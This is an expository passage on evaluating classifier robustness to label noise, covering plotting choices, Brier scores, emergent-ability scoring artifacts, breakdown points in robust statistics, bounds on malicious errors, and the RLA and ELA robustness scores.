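A steep fall can come from the choice of axes, so the experimenter should plot the results in more than one way. One alternative is to put the signal factor, λ, on the horizontal axis. For the invented labels, λ is a straight-line function of *p*, so this only reverses and stretches the curve, but it makes experiments with different numbers of classes easier to compare because their zero points coincide. If the original axis counts rounds of mutation, the shape changes as well, because each round multiplies λ by the same factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

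A logarithmic scale for λ changes the shape of the curve more. Halving λ from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the invented classifier's accuracy by about 5 points, and the next three halvings lower it by about 18, 20 and 12 points. The cliff becomes a moderate slope because the last few levels before 75% repeatedly halve the remaining signal. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero or negative values, so this plot should supplement the ordinary one.

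The vertical axis needs a similar check. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, but most classifiers also give every class a probability. Suppose an idealised classifier gives probabilities that match the proportions of the training labels, as the networks tested by Drory and colleagues roughly did. The table compares the invented accuracies with two graded scores for this classifier. The Brier score is the average over examples of Σ(*y*ⱼ − *ŷ*ⱼ)², where *ŷ*ⱼ is the probability given to class *j* and *y*ⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and giving four classes equal probability scores 0.75.

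| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Probability of the right class | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 100% | 0 |
| 40% | 93% | 60% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 86% | 40% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 56% | 30% | 0.65 |
| 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 8% | 20% | 0.85 |

As the share of wrong labels grows, the probability of the right class falls in a straight line and the Brier score rises smoothly. Only accuracy drops sharply, because a decision depends only on which class has the highest probability. At 60% wrong labels, the right class leads by 40% to 20%, which leaves plenty of room for random error. At 74%, it leads by 26% to less than 25%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form: if an answer counts as correct only when a continuous score *Z* exceeds a threshold τ, the measured ability is *P*(*Z* > τ), which can change sharply even when *Z*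 changes smoothly. Here *Z* is the right class's lead over its closest rival, and τ is zero.

The same issue arose with language models, which seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as they grew. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps might be an artifact of the scoring rule. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that jumps in all-or-nothing scores, such as exact match, could disappear when the same models were scored with smoother measures.

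Continuous scores don't remove every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two collections of multiple-choice questions, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three improved markedly only after the pretraining loss, the model's average penalty for predicting text badly, fell below a certain value. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others, and that some jumps appear as two clusters of results across training seeds. Changing the score can therefore help show whether a jump depends on how performance is measured.

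A cliff that appears only in accuracy still matters to anyone who acts on the classifier's decisions, but it doesn't show that learning stopped suddenly. The DNA experiment may be an example. The differences in base frequencies shrink smoothly to zero at 75% and then reverse, so the Bayes classifier's average probability for the right genome should pass smoothly through about one third. Karr and Ruane counted only the decisions, but the classifier already calculates the probabilities needed to check this.

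*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that pooling easy and hard examples can create an apparent threshold even when each group's curve is smoother. Pooling can also hide a real drop. If half of the validation examples fail abruptly at 60% corruption and the other half at 74%, the combined curve has two smaller steps, which would look like a slope if the tested corruption levels were too far apart. Plotting separate curves for each class, and for examples that are easy or hard for classifiers trained on clean data, would reveal both effects.

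### The breakdown point in robust statistics

Statisticians use a similar term for something different. The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace, in the worst possible way, to make the estimate useless. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and the simple version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. For a dataset *Z* of *n* observations and an estimate β̂, that version is

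ε\* = min{*m*/*n* : sup ‖β̂(*Z̃*) − β̂(*Z*)‖ = ∞},

where *Z̃* is the dataset after someone replaces *m* observations with arbitrary values, and "sup" means the largest change that any replacement could cause. As *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) notes, the breakdown point is 1/*n* for the mean and 1/2 for the median. Replacing one income in a survey with an enormous number can move the average as far as anyone likes, but moving the median without limit takes about half the answers.

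This definition works poorly for classifiers. A linear classifier assigns classes by the sign of *b* + β·*x*, so multiplying *b* and β by a thousand changes no decision. What matters is the direction of β, which sets the angle of the dividing line. Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, therefore proposed

ε = min{*m*/*n* : β̂(*Z̃*)·β₀ ≤ 0},

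where β₀ is the true direction. The classifier breaks down when bad data turn its direction by at least 90 degrees, at which point it may be no better than guessing. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) notes that later work extended the definition to more than two classes.

Zhao and colleagues illustrated it with two classes of 100 points each, centred at 1 and −1 on the horizontal axis. They replaced one point in the positive class with an outlier at about −240. That point, 0.5% of the data, raised the error rates of AdaBoost, logistic regression and an SVM, all standard methods, to about 45%, although the best possible rule has an error rate of 16%. The coefficients stayed finite, so by the older definition the classifiers had not broken down.

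They proved that one suitably placed outlier is always enough if the method is linear and its loss has no upper limit. The penalty for a misclassified point then grows with the point's distance from the dividing line, so a single remote point can outweigh all the others. Capping the loss limits that influence. In a simulation with ten input features, a method with a capped loss stayed close to the lowest achievable error however far away they put the outlier, while the error of the other three methods ended up close to that of guessing.

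In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a model in which each training example has a probability β of being replaced by anything an adversary likes. They proved that no method can guarantee an error below ε if β is ε/(1 + ε) or more. With random label errors, the limit for two classes is 50%. This limit is higher because random errors largely cancel out, whereas an adversary can make all the bad examples bias the classifier in the same direction.

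Suppose a share β of the training examples is malicious, and two rules disagree only on inputs that make up a share ε of the genuine data. Genuine examples of those inputs arrive at a rate of (1 − β)ε. If an adversary supplies the same inputs with the opposite label at an equal rate, so that β = (1 − β)ε, the two rules cannot be distinguished from the data. Solving for β gives the limit, ε/(1 + ε). To guarantee an error below 10%, the malicious share must therefore be below 9.1%; for an error below 1%, it must be below about 1%.

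The adversary's advantage comes mainly from controlling the inputs or choosing which examples to corrupt. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that a learner that picks the rule that best fits the data needs no more training examples under malicious label noise, where the adversary can tamper only with labels, than under random label noise. But it also gives an example where poisoning a fairly modest share of the training data leads to a disastrous rule.

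The invented midpoint of 69% therefore does not measure security, because a few planted examples could still break a classifier that withstands that many random errors. Calling the result "the midpoint under random label noise" avoids the confusion that "breakdown point" could cause.

### Scores that reduce the curve to one number

Researchers who compare many classifiers often want a single number for robustness. A common one is the relative loss of accuracy, RLA = (*A*₀ − *A*ₓ)/*A*₀, where *A*₀ is accuracy with clean training data and *A*ₓ is accuracy at noise level *x*. This measure favors classifiers that have low accuracy even with clean data. For example, a two-class guesser that stays at 50% accuracy has an RLA of 0, the score for perfect robustness.

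Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, proposed the equalized loss of accuracy (ELA) to correct this:

ELA = (100 − *A*ₓ)/*A*₀ = RLA + (100 − *A*₀)/*A*₀,

with accuracies in per cent and lower scores better. The second term penalises a poor start. They compared a decision tree with an SVM on 32 datasets with 10% wrong labels. On one about types of glass, the SVM's accuracy fell from 71.4 to 65.2%, and the tree's from 66.1 to 64.5%. RLA favours the tree (0.02 against 0.09), although the SVM was still more accurate. ELA favours the SVM (0.49 against 0.54).

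ELA still has no fixed value for a classifier that has learned nothing. The two-class guesser scores (100 − 50)/50 = 1, and so does a classifier that falls from 100% to 0%. In the invented example, the classifier with 8% accuracy at the 80% level scores 92/96 = 0.96, while a four-class guesser, which is right three times as often, scores 75/25 = 3. Because ELA divides by clean accuracy, the first classifier's high clean accuracy improves its score even after it has started to avoid the right answers.

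ELA also describes only one noise level. At 20% wrong labels, the invented classifier has an ELA of 0.05, which does not reveal the drop near 70%. ELA can help rank classifiers at a noise level users expect to meet, provided the report also gives kappa at that level.
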